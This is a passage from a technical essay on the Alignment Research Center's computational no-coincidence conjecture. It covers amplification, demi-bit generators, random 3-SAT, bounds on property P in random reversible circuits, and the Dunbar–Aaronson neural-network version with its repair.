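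Each round then multiplies the error rate by at most 1 − δ, and the number of rounds is unlimited. After m rounds, the verifier wrongly accepts at most 1% × (1 − δ)^m of the random circuits without property P, which falls below any chosen ε if m is large enough. Getting from 1% to one in a million takes 14 rounds if δ is 1/2 and 917 if δ is 1/100.

The verifier becomes slower with each round, because it has to run the previous verifier on the larger circuit f(C). If f turns a circuit of size s into one of size s², each round doubles the exponent in the running time, and a verifier that started with s³ steps needs s^49,152 steps after 14 rounds. This is still a polynomial, as the conjecture requires, but the bounds on the running time and the advice length may grow exponentially in 1/ε. De Bona also warns that assuming the same growth in every round may be optimistic. The standard translation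 writes out the whole computation of the verifier whose mistakes it describes, so a slower verifier leads to a larger f(C), and the exponent could roughly square in each round instead of doubling.

The argument does not reach NP = coNP because of the verifier's running time. A verifier that never makes a mistake needs an error rate below one divided by the number of circuits. For n = 20 and δ = 1/2, there are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits, so about 232,500 rounds would be enough. But the required number of rounds increases with n, so the running time is no longer polynomial. An earlier version of De Bona's argument used a stronger assumption, under which the running time might grow only in proportion to m. One of Hilton's colleagues replied that this would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, and thought it unlikely that anyone could easily show such an equivalence.

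De Bona thinks the conjecture is probably false and that the amplified version should reduce confidence in it, though by how much is unclear. Hilton found the amplified version plausible but saw no reason why Reduction-Regularity should hold. He said that even a proof of the amplification without the extra assumption would not significantly lower his confidence in the conjecture, although it would be useful to know how the resources a verifier needs depend on ε. This fits ARC's earlier guess that a verifier exists for every ε but might need resources exponential in 1/ε.

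One set of circuits gives a reason to doubt the assumption. It contains the circuits that lack property P and that can be printed, within a fixed polynomial time limit, by a program at least eight bits shorter than the circuit's ordinary description. Fewer than 1% of random circuits are in this set, so the assumption applies to it. De Bona suggests translating a set like this first into the satisfiability problem and then into property P, which he expects to remove any structure. But the translation quickly produces a much larger circuit, so the original circuit and the translation program together are a short description of the result. Every translated circuit that lacks property P is therefore in the same set, and δ is zero.

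To avoid this, a translation would have to produce circuits hardly longer than its inputs, or take much longer to run than the size of its output suggests. The usual translations do neither. Amplification might still work for other verifiers, but it can't improve one that accepts circuits because they have short descriptions. ARC has more reason to worry about the possibility that 99% is no easier than 100%, which De Bona's argument leaves open, than about the amplified conjecture.

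### What failure would look like

The conjecture can also be stated as the claim that some coNP set contains 99% of random circuits and no circuit with property P. The set consists of the circuits for which V rejects every advice string, and it is coNP because an accepted advice string certifies that a circuit is outside it. The conjecture is false if every coNP set that contains 99% of random circuits also contains a circuit with property P. In that case, any list of suspicious features a verifier could look for would either miss some circuit with property P or match more than 1% of random circuits.

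A similar idea appears in the theory of pseudorandomness, where Steven Rudich proposed generators called demi-bits in 1997. Such a generator turns n random bits into n + 1 bits, so its range, the set of strings it can produce, leaves out at least half of the strings of that length. Rudich's conjecture, as Krajíček (2026) states it in *Failure of the strong feasible disjunction property*, is that any NP set containing more than a tiny share of all strings must contain a string from the range. If the conjecture is true, there is no general way to give short proofs that strings lie outside the range. Rudich's candidate generator uses the subset-sum problem, which involves adding up a hidden selection of numbers from a list.

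If the conjecture is false, the set of circuits with property P intersects every large enough coNP set. The range of a demi-bit generator has a similar property, but for NP sets. Because of this difference, a demi-bit generator cannot be used directly as a counterexample. Its range is itself an NP set, since the seed certifies that a string belongs to it. If the generator adds seven bits instead of one, its range contains at most 1 in 128 of all strings, so a verifier could accept the whole range by checking the seed and still stay within the one per cent allowance.

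In two other respects, a failure of the conjecture would require less than demi-bits do. Rudich's generators have to defeat adversaries that may use a different circuit for each n, while V is a single algorithm. The outputs of his generators also have to intersect extremely sparse sets, whereas the circuits with property P only have to intersect sets that contain 99% of random circuits.

A sceptic could also encode the claim that a string b lies outside a generator's range as a circuit, but V can handle such circuits without proofs. Let D output 1 on a seed if the generator turns that seed into b. ARC's construction converts D into a reversible circuit that has property P exactly when b lies outside the range. If demi-bits exist, most of these claims have no short proofs. V can still accept every circuit it recognises as coming from this construction, including those that lack property P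 because b is in the range.

*Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (Ren, Wang and Zhong, 2025) constructs demi-bits generators from a strengthened version of learning parity with noise, a standard cryptographic assumption. Suppose there are 100 unknown bits and 1,000 random equations, each giving the sum modulo 2 of some of the bits, and about a tenth of the answers are wrong. The strengthened assumption is that no proof system can efficiently prove that a given list of 1,000 answers could not have come from equations with so few errors. Almost no random list could have come from such equations, since the fraction that could is less than one in 10¹²⁰.

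In this example, the statements that lack short proofs are exactly the ones that chance predicts. A random list is unlikely to fit the equations, and when one does, this can be proved easily by giving the solution and the positions of the errors. The no-coincidence conjecture concerns only improbable events, so many ordinary truths about random objects could lack short proofs without making the conjecture any less likely.

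### Random 3-SAT

The comparison with random 3-SAT has the same problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses. Each clause specifies a value, true or false, for each of three variables, and is satisfied if at least one of them has its specified value. A random assignment satisfies a given clause with probability 7/8. With n variables and 10n random clauses, the expected number of satisfying assignments is therefore 2^n × (7/8)^(10n), or about 0.53^n. For n = 100 this is about 10⁻²⁸, so almost every such formula is unsatisfiable.

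A refutation is a proof that no assignment works. In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi showed that in resolution, the most studied method, the shortest refutation of such a random formula is almost always exponentially long. Others have since proved similar results for some stronger methods. Many theorists take this as evidence that no method gives short refutations, which would mean that NP differs from coNP. The notes titled *refuting NCP* mention this evidence and add that a different type of proof might still be short.

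We should expect a formula with 10n clauses to be unsatisfiable, so its unsatisfiability needs no explanation. A satisfiable formula would be a coincidence, and a satisfying assignment certifies that the formula is satisfiable.

With 3n clauses, by contrast, almost every random formula can be satisfied. A version of the no-coincidence conjecture for this case asks for a verifier that accepts every unsatisfiable formula, given the right advice, and rejects 99% of random formulas. This version is true, but for an uninteresting reason. Known algorithms quickly find a satisfying assignment for almost every random formula with 3n clauses, so the verifier can run one of them and accept exactly when it fails to find one. It then accepts every unsatisfiable formula and almost no random ones. Because the verifier needs no advice, this works however long the refutations are.

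For circuits, the corresponding algorithm would find an input that violates property P in almost every random circuit. Nobody knows a faster way to find such an input than trying inputs one by one, and if random reversible circuits are pseudorandom permutations, there is no fast way. Hard 3-SAT formulas therefore differ from circuits with property P, whether the formulas have many clauses or few.

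*refuting NCP* tried to build a counterexample from random formulas, but the attempt was withdrawn after Hilton objected that the property it relied on was not improbable enough.

### What a disproof would prove

As De Bona pointed out, disproving the repaired conjecture would prove that NP differs from coNP, and therefore that P differs from NP. Nobody has proved either statement in half a century of trying, so an unconditional disproof is not a realistic prospect.

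A conditional disproof is more plausible. It would assume an unproved hypothesis at least as strong as NP ≠ coNP and show that every verifier fails. Nobody appears to have published one. Research on demi-bits has been active since 2025, most recently with *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026), but it is about how long proofs must be and does not involve property P.

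The usual hypotheses of cryptography are hard to apply because they concern objects that an efficient process can generate. If such a process always outputs circuits with property P, its random bits can serve as the advice string, however many it uses, just as the seed does for a scrambled circuit. The circuits that V misses would have to be circuits that no such process produces.

A nonconstructive argument might get around this, as Neyman suggested, and the work on demi-bits contains an example. Krajíček describes a 2025 theorem by Rahul Ilango, who assumed that demi-bits exist and proved that a single generator then works against every proof system, meaning that each system can prove with short proofs that a string is outside the generator's range for only finitely many strings. The generator XORs the output of a demi-bit generator with one of n fixed strings. A counting argument shows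 that almost any choice of the n strings works, without identifying a particular choice. A disproof of the no-coincidence conjecture could similarly show that every verifier misses some circuit without identifying the circuit.

A conditional disproof would be only as convincing as its hypothesis. Krajíček is wary of calling the demi-bit conjecture plausible. He argues that almost nothing is known about what large unrestricted circuits can do, so it is more accurate to say that a hypothesis limiting their power is consistent with present knowledge. He adds that two contradictory hypotheses can both be consistent in this sense.

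A nonconstructive disproof might also leave much of ARC's idea intact. The conjecture covers every circuit with property P, so one missed circuit for each of infinitely many n would refute it, even if a verifier recognised all the others. In *Circuit Conspiracies*, a talk about testing quantum computers, Aaronson (2024) asked whether most quantum circuits that almost always give one particular output have properties that make them easy to tell apart from random circuits. Exceptions that rare would not settle his question, which he connected to a problem of Christiano's about most of the neural networks that never produce a particular string. Both problems are open.

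## How improbable the property is in a random circuit

ARC's claim that property P is an outrageous coincidence relies on a probability of e^(−2^n), which comes from treating a random reversible circuit as a truly random permutation. Nobody has proved that this is justified, and for large n the probability is certainly wrong. But existing theorems about random reversible circuits show that property P is rare in them, and roughly how rare.

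### How random circuits treat a few inputs

Gay and colleagues study what a random circuit does to k inputs at once. They call a random permutation ε-approximately k-wise independent if, for any k different inputs, the probability of any event involving the k outputs is within ε of what it would be if the outputs were k different strings drawn at random.

Their main theorem concerns circuits whose m wires form a square grid. The gate positions are fixed, each gate acts on three neighbouring wires, and only the choice of gate is random. At a depth of about √m × k³, ignoring logarithmic factors, such circuits are k-wise independent with an error of 2^(−k√m), for k up to an exponential in √m. The theorem builds on one about wires in a line, where a depth of about m × k² gives an error of 2^(−km). For a fixed k, these depths amount to about m^1.5 gates on the grid and m² on the line. Much shallower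 circuits of either shape would fail even for k = 2, because wires that are far apart could not influence each other.

The proof models the path of the k strings through the circuit as a random walk. Applying a random permutation to a block of wires is almost the same as overwriting the block with fresh random bits in every string, except that strings that differed on the block must still differ there. Overwriting two blocks that together cover all the wires would randomise everything. Gay and colleagues show that random permutations of two overlapping blocks come close to this when the strings differ on the blocks, and that the walk quickly leaves the configurations in which they don't. A lemma from quantum physics then gives a lower bound on the spectral gap, the fraction by which each layer is guaranteed to shrink the remaining deviation from randomness. For the grid, they run line circuits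 along every row and then every column, and repeat this about k log k times.

### A bound from pairs of outputs

The joint distribution of a random circuit's outputs on pairs of inputs is enough to bound the probability that the circuit has property P. Call an input that ends in n zeros a hit if its output also ends in n zeros. In ARC's circuits the expected number of hits is exactly 2^n, because every wire enters a gate in every layer and a random gate sends any three bits to three uniformly random bits. If each pair of outputs behaved like two different random strings, the variance of the number of hits would be slightly less than 2^n.

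By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a random quantity lands at least a distance d from its mean is at most its variance divided by d². A circuit with property P has no hits, which is a distance of 2^n from the mean. The chance of property P is therefore at most

2^n / (2^n)² = 2^(−n).

For n = 20, this bound is just under one in a million. It is far weaker than e^(−2^n), but it only assumes that the circuit behaves like a random permutation on any two inputs.

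The small errors in the theorem could still spoil the bound, since there are about 2^(4n) pairs of inputs and each pair contributes its own error. The total is harmless only if ε is well below 2^(−3n). The theorem for wires in a line easily meets this condition. With 3n wires and k = 2, its error is 2^(−6n), which adds only about 2^(−4n) to the chance of property P. The grid theorem does not meet the condition, since for n = 20 and k = 2 its error is about 1 in 46,000 and the condition requires less than 1 in 10¹⁸.

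ARC's circuits reassign the wires to gates at random in every layer, but the bound still holds. For k = 2, Gay and colleagues show that a layer of the line circuit shrinks the deviation by at least a constant factor. Relabelling the wires does not change this factor, and averaging over all relabellings cannot make it worse. ARC's layers mix at least as well as that average because they leave no wire without a gate. After n² layers the deviation is exponentially small in n², which is far below 2^(−3n) once n is large. For example, if two inputs differ on a single wire, a random gate on that wire leaves them differing on exactly one wire with probability 3/7. For n = 20, the chance that the difference is still confined to one wire after 400 layers is about 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

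The fraction of random circuits with property P tends to zero as n grows, and the proof relies on no unproved assumptions. Jacob Hilton considers the conjecture's two wordings equivalent when this fraction tends to zero.

An argument that uses only pairs of outputs cannot give a much better bound than 2^(−n). Consider a random affine permutation, in which each output bit is the sum modulo 2 of some of the input bits, possibly flipped. Any two or three of its outputs behave exactly like different random strings. Its hits are the solutions of n linear equations in 2n unknowns. With probability about 2^(−n) the equations are redundant, and in half of those cases they contradict each other, so there are no hits. A random affine permutation has property P with probability about 2^(−n−1), which is within a factor of two of Chebyshev's bound. Independence of any four outputs rules out such examples,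 and the same argument with the fourth power of the distance from the mean in place of the square then gives a bound of about 3 × 2^(−2n), or 1 in 370 billion for n = 20.

### The unproved belief in pseudorandomness

The Alignment Research Center relies on a much stronger statement, that random reversible circuits are pseudorandom permutations. K-wise independence concerns only a fixed number of outputs, whereas a pseudorandom permutation must look like a random permutation to every efficient test, including tests that choose their inputs as they go and examine any polynomial number of outputs. Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba (2026), in *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes*, attribute the conjecture to Gowers and describe it as still wide open. A proof is unlikely soon, because it would imply that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist,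 and hence that P ≠ NP.

The main argument for the belief has also weakened. It relied on a 2005 conjecture by Hoory, Magen, Myers and Rackoff, which set the threshold at four inputs because algebraic examples, the simplest being affine permutations, pass every test on three inputs but are still easy to recognise. In 2025 Dujmovic, Pelecanos and Tessaro refuted a common version of the conjecture, in which each round of the computation can act on all the wires but each output bit of a round depends on a bounded number of input bits. This version remains false if four is replaced by any larger constant.

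Dujmovic and colleagues have now also refuted the quantum version. They apply random gates from the Clifford group, which leave an easily recognised structure in the circuit's outputs, and about once every m² steps they insert a gate from outside the group. These extra gates occur often enough for the circuit to pass every test that uses a fixed number of queries, but too rarely to destroy the structure. Both refutations use specially chosen distributions, so they leave open whether circuits with uniformly random gates are pseudorandom. However, they show that looking random on a few inputs is poor evidence of pseudorandomness.

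He and O'Donnell also proved that if one-way functions exist, then reversible circuits of a fixed polynomial size can be pseudorandom even against tests that run much longer than the circuits do. They build these circuits with a classical method for constructing ciphers, so this result also does not cover circuits whose gates are drawn at random.

Even a proof of pseudorandomness would not establish that property P is rare. Any pseudorandom permutation can be changed to have property P by swapping the output of each hit with that of another input that has the same first 2n bits and whose output does not end in n zeros. An efficient test could detect the change only by finding one of the altered inputs, and each attempt succeeds with probability about 2^(−n). Hilton has described the rarity of property P as a very weak consequence of the pseudorandomness conjecture. However, the rarity follows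 only from a stronger conjecture that allows tests to run for about 2^n steps, so the theorem about pairs is firmer support.

### Circuits that have the property for a reason

Property P cannot be as rare as e^(−2^n) for large n, because the circuit that flips every bit has it. A random draw produces this circuit, as layers that change nothing followed by one layer of NOTs, with probability 40,320^(−n³), or about e^(−10.6n³). This lower bound on the frequency of P exceeds e^(−2^n) from n = 16 onwards, and the gap widens quickly.

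The same would happen with any property. Drawing a circuit with polynomially many gates takes polynomially many random choices, so each possible circuit has probability at least 2^(-p(n)) for some polynomial p. Any property that occurs at all is at least that likely. Since 2^n outgrows every polynomial, the probability cannot be as small as 2^(-2^n) when n is large.

A far more common structure is a surviving bit, which enters on one of the last n wires as a 0 and always leaves on one of them as a 1. For n = 20, about one random circuit in 10⁴²⁶ has property P for this reason, compared with one in 10³⁶⁸⁴⁴ that flips every bit and one in 10⁴⁵⁵³⁹¹ that has P by chance.

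To find out whether some other structure is much more common, we need a better upper bound, which requires independence among more than four outputs. In *Incompressibility and spectral gaps of random circuits*, Chen, Haah and colleagues (2024) studied circuits that use ARC's 40,320 gates but place them one at a time on three randomly chosen wires. They proved that about m²k gates, ignoring logarithmic factors, make any k outputs behave almost like k different random strings. Earlier results had not achieved linear growth in k.

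The argument about hits, applied to the k-th power of the distance, shows that the chance of property P is at most roughly 2^(−nk/2). A circuit with s gates allows k to be about s/n², so the chance is at most about 2^(−s/n), with a logarithmic factor in the exponent. The lower bound comes from looking at one of the last n wires. Each gate misses this wire with probability 1 − 1/n, and a gate that touches it either always keeps or always flips its bit with probability 1/35. The chance that every gate does one of these things is therefore about e^(−0.97s/n). In half of these cases the number of flips is odd, so the wire's bit is always flipped and the circuit has property P.

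The two bounds have the same form. In a circuit with n³ gates, the number ARC specifies, property P occurs with frequency about 2^(−n²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Circuits with a single undisturbed wire already occur at roughly this frequency, and other structures cannot make P much more common. That is encouraging for the conjecture, although a verifier might still fail on the rare circuits with more complicated structures.

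The proofs leave a wider gap for ARC's own layered circuits. Gay and colleagues establish a spectral gap for a layer that shrinks in proportion to 1/k, which limits k to about √n after n² layers and gives an upper bound of about 2^(−n^1.5). *More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* (Gretta, He and Pelecanos, 2024) reduces the number of gates to about mk log(1/ε), but this helps little here because ε has to be exponentially small. A spectral gap that stayed constant for every k up to about n would improve the bound to 2^(−cn²) for some constant c, in line with the frequency of surviving bits. *Random unitary circuits with constant spectral gap* (2026) contains a result of this kind for quantum circuits but does not cover reversible ones.

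### Where luck runs out

None of these bounds separates circuits that have property P for a reason from circuits that have it by luck. That requires multiplying the chance of no hits under the random-permutation model by the number of circuits. In each layer of ARC's distribution, there are (3n)!/(6^n × n!) ways to group 3n wires into n triples and 40,320^n ways to choose the gates.

| n | Gates | Circuits | Chance of no hits by luck | Expected lucky circuits |
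|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10⁶⁴¹⁴ | 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁹⁶⁹ |
| 15 | 3,375 | 10²²⁸⁰⁹ | 10⁻¹⁴²³¹ | 10⁸⁵⁷⁸ |
| 16 | 4,096 | 10²⁷⁹⁰⁷ | 10⁻²⁸⁴⁶² | 10⁻⁵⁵⁵ |
| 20 | 8,000 | 10⁵⁶⁰³³ | 10⁻⁴⁵⁵³⁹¹ | 10⁻³⁹⁹³⁵⁸ |

By this estimate, there are huge numbers of lucky circuits of ARC's shape up to n = 15, and there should be none from n = 16 on. Some circuits compute the same permutation, so there are fewer distinct permutations than circuits, which can only lower the threshold.

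Much larger circuits can have the property by chance, but the verifier then has enough time to try every input. For n = 20, a circuit has 60 wires, and placing gates one at a time gives about e^(21s) circuits of s gates. Circuits that have the property by chance should therefore appear only once 21s exceeds 2^20, at about 50,000 gates. Trying all 2^40 inputs then takes 2^40 × s gate operations, which is at most 441s³. For other values of n, the number 21 changes only in proportion to log n, so the time remains polynomial in the size of the circuit.

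The verifier can handle lucky circuits without identifying them, by trying every input whenever s² is at least 2^n. This takes at most s⁵ gate operations and needs no advice string. The rule covers ARC's default circuits up to n = 29. In circuits too small for the rule, luck alone should not produce property P once n is more than about 10. The rule does not help with circuits that combine luck with a little structure, such as a few wires that never affect the others, because these can have property P at much smaller sizes.

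### Gate sets that make the conjecture trivial

All of this depends on which gates the circuits use. If random circuits used only Toffoli gates, the conjecture would be trivially true, because the all-zeros input always maps to itself and is therefore a hit. For the same reason, such circuits are not even 1-wise independent.

A reader of ARC's post wondered how Gay and colleagues avoid this problem, since their theorem also holds for a smaller set of gates that includes the Toffoli gate. Each gate in that set applies one of the 16 functions of two bits and flips a third bit if the result is 1. For the Toffoli gate, the function is AND. Eight of the 16 functions give 1 on the input 00, so half the gates change 000, and a random circuit quickly moves the all-zeros input elsewhere.

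Two-wire gates fail for another reason. There are only 24 of them, all affine, so any circuit made of them is affine too. The verifier can then check for hits by solving n linear equations, which takes polynomial time and no advice. If random circuits were made of these gates, the verifier could decide every one of them exactly and accept all circuits that contain any other kind of gate. The conjecture would be true, but we would learn nothing about explanations from it. Three-wire gates are the smallest that avoid this problem, and nobody knows a comparable shortcut for circuits that can use all 40,320 of them.

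## Whether the conjecture carries over to neural networks

Property P is a coincidence only because random reversible circuits give outputs that look unrelated to one another. Neural networks with random weights don't always behave this way. John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson worked out which ones do in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (October 2025, revised January 2026). The answer depends only on the average value of the network's activation function. They used this result to propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks. As worded, their version fails for a reason unrelated to explanations, but a small change fixes that fault.

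### Networks with random weights

These networks take a list of n numbers and pass it through a series of layers, each with n neurons. The network's width is n, and its depth is the number of layers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds the products to get a sum z. It then applies a fixed function σ, the activation function, and sends σ(z) to every neuron in the next layer. The network's outputs are the sums z in the last layer. Common activation functions include ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, GELU, a smoothed form of ReLU, and tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1.

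Before training a network, developers give it random weights, a step called initialisation. Dunbar and Aaronson draw each weight from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and leave out bias terms, the constants that many networks add to each sum. They scale the inputs so that the squares of the n numbers average 1, which is already true of any list of 1s and −1s. They choose the variance of the weights so that the sums stay about the same size from layer to layer. This variance is 1/n in the first layer and 1/(n⟨σ²⟩) in later ones, where ⟨σ²⟩ is the average of σ(z)² over a standard Gaussian z. For ReLU, ⟨σ²⟩ is 1/2, so the variance in later layers is 2/n, which practitioners call Kaiming initialisation.

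For any single input, a wide random network gives outputs that look like independent Gaussian numbers. Comparing two inputs is harder. Their correlation k is the average of the products of their corresponding entries. It is 1 for identical inputs and −1 for opposite ones, and two inputs made of 1s and −1s that differ in a quarter of their places have a correlation of 0.5. When both inputs pass through the same random neuron, its weighted sums for the two inputs are Gaussian variables with correlation k.

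Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem describes how this correlation changes with depth when no input is a multiple of another. If the activation function is nonlinear and ⟨σ(z)⟩ = 0, the correlation between any two inputs shrinks exponentially as layers are added. If ⟨σ(z)⟩ is not 0, the correlation tends to a positive limit. Tanh has zero mean because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). ReLU has a mean of 0.399 and GELU a mean of 0.282, so each meets the zero-mean condition only after its mean is subtracted.

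### The map from one layer to the next

A neuron's sum is Σ wⱼσ(zⱼ), where the wⱼ are its weights and the zⱼ are the sums in the layer before. For two inputs, the covariance of the neuron's sums is the variance of a weight times Σ σ(zⱼ)σ(z′ⱼ). In a very wide layer, that total is close to n times its average. The new correlation therefore depends only on the old one, through the map

C(k) = ⟨σ(z₁)σ(z₂)⟩ / ⟨σ(z)²⟩,

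where z₁ and z₂ are standard Gaussian variables with correlation k.

Hermite polynomials make this map easy to understand. The first four are 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z, and the rest come from the series

e^(tz − t²/2) = Σ Heₘ(z) tᵐ/m!.

If we multiply the series for z₁ by the same series for z₂, with s in place of t, and take the average, we get e^(kst). Matching the powers of s and t on both sides shows that ⟨Heᵢ(z₁)Heⱼ(z₂)⟩ is i! × kⁱ when i and j are equal and 0 otherwise. For example, ⟨(z₁² − 1)(z₂² − 1)⟩ = 2k². Dunbar and Aaronson derive the same identity from Mehler's formula, a classical result about correlated Gaussians, in *Wide Neural Networks at Initialization can be Random Functions*, an earlier draft of the paper.

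Any activation function with a finite ⟨σ²⟩ is a sum of Hermite polynomials, σ = Σ aₘHeₘ. Substituting this into the map removes every cross term and leaves

C(k) = c₀ + c₁k + c₂k² + c₃k³ + …, with cₘ = m! × aₘ² / ⟨σ²⟩.

The coefficients are nonnegative, and they sum to 1 because identical inputs stay identical, which means C(1) = 1. The new correlation is therefore a weighted average of 1, k, k² and so on. The constant term has weight c₀ = ⟨σ⟩²/⟨σ²⟩, so C(0) = 0 exactly when the activation function has zero mean.

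If c₀ is 0 and σ is not a straight line, some weight falls on k² or higher powers. For k between 0 and 1 these are smaller than k, so

C(k) ≤ c₁k + (1 − c₁)k² < k.

Each layer lowers the correlation, and once it is small, each layer multiplies it by about c₁. A negative correlation shrinks at least as fast as a positive one of the same size, because |C(k)| is never more than C(|k|). The theorem requires a nonlinear function because σ(z) = z has zero mean, but its map, C(k) = k, leaves every correlation unchanged.

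When c₀ is positive and the slope of the map at k = 1 is at most 1, the curve C(k) lies above the diagonal everywhere below k = 1, and every correlation climbs towards 1. If the slope is more than 1, the curve crosses the diagonal once between 0 and 1, and every correlation settles at the crossing. For C(k) = 0.1 + 0.9k³, the crossing is at about 0.10. The limit is above 0 in both cases, so inputs never become completely unrelated, however deep the network is.

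### ReLU and a zero-mean alternative

For ReLU, the averages can be worked out exactly:

C(k) = [√(1 − k²) + k(π − arccos k)] / π.

At k = 0 this gives 1/π, or about 0.32. Two uncorrelated inputs become correlated after a single layer because ReLU's output is never negative, so the activations for every input have a positive average.

For comparison, the activation function σ(z) = z + (z² − 1)/√2 has only two nonzero Hermite coefficients, a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 1/√2, so ⟨σ²⟩ = 1 + 2 × 1/2 = 2 and C(k) = (k + k²)/2.

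| Layers passed | ReLU, starting at 0 | z + (z² − 1)/√2, starting at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.258 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.162 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.002 |

After 100 layers the ReLU correlation reaches 0.996, so a deep random ReLU network gives almost the same output for every input. It is therefore no coincidence if the network never gives an all-negative output. ARC's first draft of the conjecture had the same problem, because deep random circuits of ordinary gates tend to be constant.

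Subtracting 0.399 from ReLU is enough to change this, because it removes c₀ and raises c₁ to 0.73. Two inputs with a correlation of 0.5 then have a correlation of 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two. With ordinary ReLU, the correlation rises to 0.61 after one layer.

The tanh function decorrelates inputs much more slowly, since its c₁ is about 0.93 and a small correlation loses only 7% per layer. Dunbar and Aaronson plotted tanh(4x) instead of tanh(x) to make the effect visible. Their result fits earlier evidence that random tanh networks tend to compute complicated functions, while random ReLU networks tend to compute simple ones. *Neural Redshift: Random Networks are not Random Functions* (2024) examined such tendencies in untrained networks, and the title of Dunbar and Aaronson's draft seems to be a response to its subtitle.

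### What the theorem leaves out

The map C(k) is exact only for infinitely wide layers. For finite width n, Dunbar and Aaronson rely on an expansion in powers of 1/n from Roberts, Yaida and Hanin's textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022). They keep the terms of order 1/n and drop those of order 1/n² without bounding them, so the theorem holds only under that approximation.

The terms of order 1/n also depend on depth, and Dunbar and Aaronson conjecture that they grow at most exponentially with the number of layers. If so, the width must probably grow exponentially with depth to keep them small. If the terms doubled in every layer, for example, a network with 30 layers would need a width of more than a billion to offset the growth. The theorem therefore applies to networks whose depth is at most proportional to log n.

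This limits how independent the outputs can be. If each layer halves the correlation and the depth is 2 log₂ n, the final correlation is around 1/n². For a width of n = 1,024, that is about one in a million after 20 layers. The correlation shrinks only as a power of the width, whereas Gay and colleagues proved that the dependence between a few outputs is exponentially small in random reversible circuits of polynomial size. Dunbar and Aaronson regard this as a remaining advantage of circuits and suggest that a network may need exponential width to match it.

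If the width were exponential in n, the conjecture would be true with no need for explanations. The verifier V is allowed time polynomial in the size of the network, so with a width of 2ⁿ it could try all 2ⁿ inputs made of 1s and −1s. For networks of any interesting size, we therefore have to account for the dependence between outputs.

The theorem also concerns a fixed set of inputs that does not grow with n, whereas a no-coincidence conjecture must concern a property of exponentially many inputs. Tiny dependences between pairs can add up over such a large set.

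### The conjecture for neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson's version, Conjecture 5.1, concerns networks with n inputs, n outputs, hidden layers of width n, tanh activations, random Gaussian weights and depth proportional to log n. It replaces property P with the property that no input made of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n entries are all negative. The two clauses about the verifier are the same as in the original, except that random networks replace random circuits.

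The depth is appropriate because similar inputs take many layers to separate. Two lists that differ in one place out of 1,000 have a correlation of 0.998. Under tanh, the gap between the correlation and 1 grows by at most about 18% per layer, so at least 34 layers are needed to bring the correlation down to 0.5. For two such lists of length n, the gap starts at 2/n, so the number of layers needed grows in proportion to log n.

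The conjecture runs into trouble with a simple count. Call an input a hit if its output is all negative. Given the activations that enter the last layer, each output is a Gaussian sum with mean 0, so it is negative with probability 1/2, independently of the other outputs. An input is therefore a hit with probability exactly 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ inputs, so the expected number of hits is exactly 1. If the outputs for different inputs were independent, the chance of no hits would be

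(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2ⁿ) ≈ 1/e, or 37%.

The inputs include opposite pairs, which the theorem excludes. A tanh network without biases sends opposite inputs to opposite outputs, but the expected number of hits is still 1, because there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs and each contains a hit with probability 2 × 2⁻ⁿ.

On this count, V would have to accept 37% of random networks and also reject 99% of them, which is impossible. In ARC's circuits, property P leaves 2n input bits free and tests n output bits, so the expected number of hits is 2ⁿ. Conjecture 5.1 leaves only n input bits free and still tests n outputs, so it lacks the surplus of inputs that made the property an outrageous coincidence.

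Counting only the random networks that lack the property, as De Bona's weak conjecture does, doesn't help either. V would then have to separate the 37% of random networks that have the property by chance from the 63% that lack it, the same hopeless task as in ARC's example of circuits that leave their first n wires alone.

### Why almost every network has the property

The figure of 37% is too low for networks of width n, because the outputs for different inputs all depend on the same last layer of weights. When n = 1,000, the last weight matrix has 1,000 rows, each holding the weights of one output. If the matrix is random, the rows point in unrelated directions, and the squared length of their sum has a standard deviation of only 4.5% of its average.

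If an input is a hit, all 1,000 rows have a negative product with its activations, instead of about half of them. The rows then lean the same way, so their sum is longer. Its squared length is about 1 + 2/π = 1.64 times the usual average, give or take 0.05. Random matrices where this ratio is above 1.3 are extremely rare, and so are hits in matrices where it is below 1.3. Adding the two probabilities shows that fewer than one random network in 100 million has any hit.

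The expected number of hits is still exactly 1, because the few networks that have hits have enormous numbers of them. The argument uses only the last layer, so it holds for any depth and any activation function, as long as the activations entering that layer are not all 0. The 37% figure would be roughly right if the hidden layers were much wider than n².

Almost every random network with 1,000 inputs therefore has the property, and V would have to accept nearly all the networks it is supposed to reject. Conjecture 5.1 is false as worded because of the choice of numbers, not the idea of using networks. The Alignment Research Center would call this an unsatisfying reason.

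### Testing half of the outputs

One repair is to require only that the first n/2 outputs are never all negative. An input makes them all negative with probability 2^(−n/2), so the expected number of such inputs is 2^(n/2). If the outputs were independent, the chance of there being no such input would be about e^(−2^(n/2)).

| Outputs tested, n = 1,000 | Expected hits | Chance of no hits if outputs were independent | Chance of no hits at width 1,000 |
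|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | above 99.999999% |
| 500 | 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ | e^(−3 × 10¹⁵⁰) | unknown, but at least 10⁻⁶³⁵ |

The shared last layer still reduces the number of hits in a typical network, but apparently not enough to matter. In 1989 the physicists Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard calculated how many random patterns a simple network with weights of 1 and −1 can store. Their result implies that a single random layer has hits if one tests fewer than about 0.83n outputs, and almost certainly has none if one tests more. This threshold is well above n/2 but below n. Nobody appears to have proved the same for deep networks. The Chebyshev argument that bounds property P in circuits fails here because hits at different inputs are too strongly dependent at this width.

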